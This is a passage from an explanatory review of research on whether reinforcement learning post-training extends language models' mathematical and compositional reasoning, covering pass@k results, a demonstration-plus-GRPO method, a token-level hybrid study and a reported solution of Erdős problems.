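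Reinforcement learning alone stayed under 3% accuracy even with twice as many training tokens. The supervised stage contributed most of the final accuracy, so in this experiment the model learned to combine functions more from the demonstrations than from the reward. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar division on string tasks, where supervised fine-tuning supplies the parts and examples of combining them, and reinforcement learning helps the model use them in chains of other lengths.

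Whether a model learns to combine skills also depends on the kind of combination. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but almost always failed when a problem needed two skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4B model learned to write programs that simulate simple physical scenes. On combinations missing from training, such as moving boxes with gravity, its share of fully correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%.

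That paper suggests that a programmer can join two simulations by combining their code, whereas a mathematician must often work out a new way to connect two methods. Both papers also tested problems that required a qualitatively different approach, and success on these generally stayed near zero after training. Reinforcement learning can extend the ways a model already combines skills, but these experiments give little evidence that it invents new ones.

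Training on combinations of skills also seems more useful than training on the skills separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that it improves the individual skills too, while training on the individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

### Moving the boundary with a few demonstrations

Cai and colleagues tried to extend what a model can solve by giving it help only where it gets stuck. Each of three rounds had the same stages:

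1. The model attempted every training problem 256 times, with three random seeds, to find which problems it could barely solve or not solve at all.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and SFT trained the model on them.
3. GRPO trained the model on a range of problems that included the hardest ones but usually kept enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

The method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely. It raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered that of a Llama model on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

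Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the three rounds, the trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. Chance alone would produce roughly as many losses as gains, so the improvement is real by this measure.

The improvement may have come from the teacher's solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. These solutions are demonstrations from another model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that such demonstrations can raise pass@k at every k. The experiment didn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate their effects. However, there were only a few dozen examples per round, and the tests used different problems. The solutions may still have taught general habits, since the teacher was told to check its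 work halfway through and consider an alternative method.

The starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solves 20.3% of MATH500 in one attempt, but another team measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without post-training. If the test often missed correct answers because of their format or length, training could have raised the scores partly by making answers easier to grade. The paper also gives two different single-attempt scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, 63.9% in one table and 46.1% in another, although the pass@256 figures agree.

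### A few decisions within each response

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who measured the 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base, investigated where in a response the improvement arises. They studied Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

They first tested literal sharpening with power sampling, which needs no training. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power, here 4, which favours responses that are already likely under the starting model. On MATH500 it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models, but on the harder AIME problems it brought no consistent improvement. Like a low temperature, power sampling makes results worse when the most common response is poor, like A in the four-response example, whereas a reward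 favours correct responses whether or not they are common.

They then built a hybrid that writes a response one token at a time. If the two models have the same most likely next token, the hybrid samples from the starting model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 reached 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain.

Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model begins nearly every response with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. Later word choices contributed more, and simple rules couldn't replace them. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but this only helps at the right moment, and making the starting model write "Wait" at places set by a fixed rule reduced its pass@1 to 4.5%.

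The table shows results for more attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead over the starting model disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid does better than the trained model at 256 attempts, which suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 indicates. The hybrid's lead over the starting model could still be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also runs two models at every step, so it uses more computation per attempt.

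These results favour a middle position. The starting model can write about 96% of a good response, so most of the necessary skill was there before training. But hybrid responses average about 6,200 tokens, so the remaining 4% is around 250 choices, and a response that needs many of them to go right may be very unlikely without training. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates solutions unavailable to the starting model, and a limited number of samples can never reveal everything a model is able to write.

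### Problems that nobody had solved

All these experiments use problems with known answers, so somebody could have demonstrated a solution. Open problems have no known solution to demonstrate. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that, in the fixed-budget run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

No training data contained a correct answer to either problem, unless an earlier solution had gone unnoticed. The two solutions are therefore better than any demonstration the model could have seen of how to solve them. If only correctness counts, they also meet the hardest target, the best response available.

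The result doesn't show which part of the model's development made the proofs possible. A model like this one depends on its pretraining text, demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning, and on the computation it uses while answering. A proof is also a long chain of steps, many of which mathematicians have demonstrated in other proofs. Copying and combining those steps could account for some of the success, as could making each step more reliable.

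Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the starting model on the same 68 problems with the same budget. With only two successes, even that comparison would leave doubt, because a starting model that solved neither problem might solve both with 100 times as many attempts.
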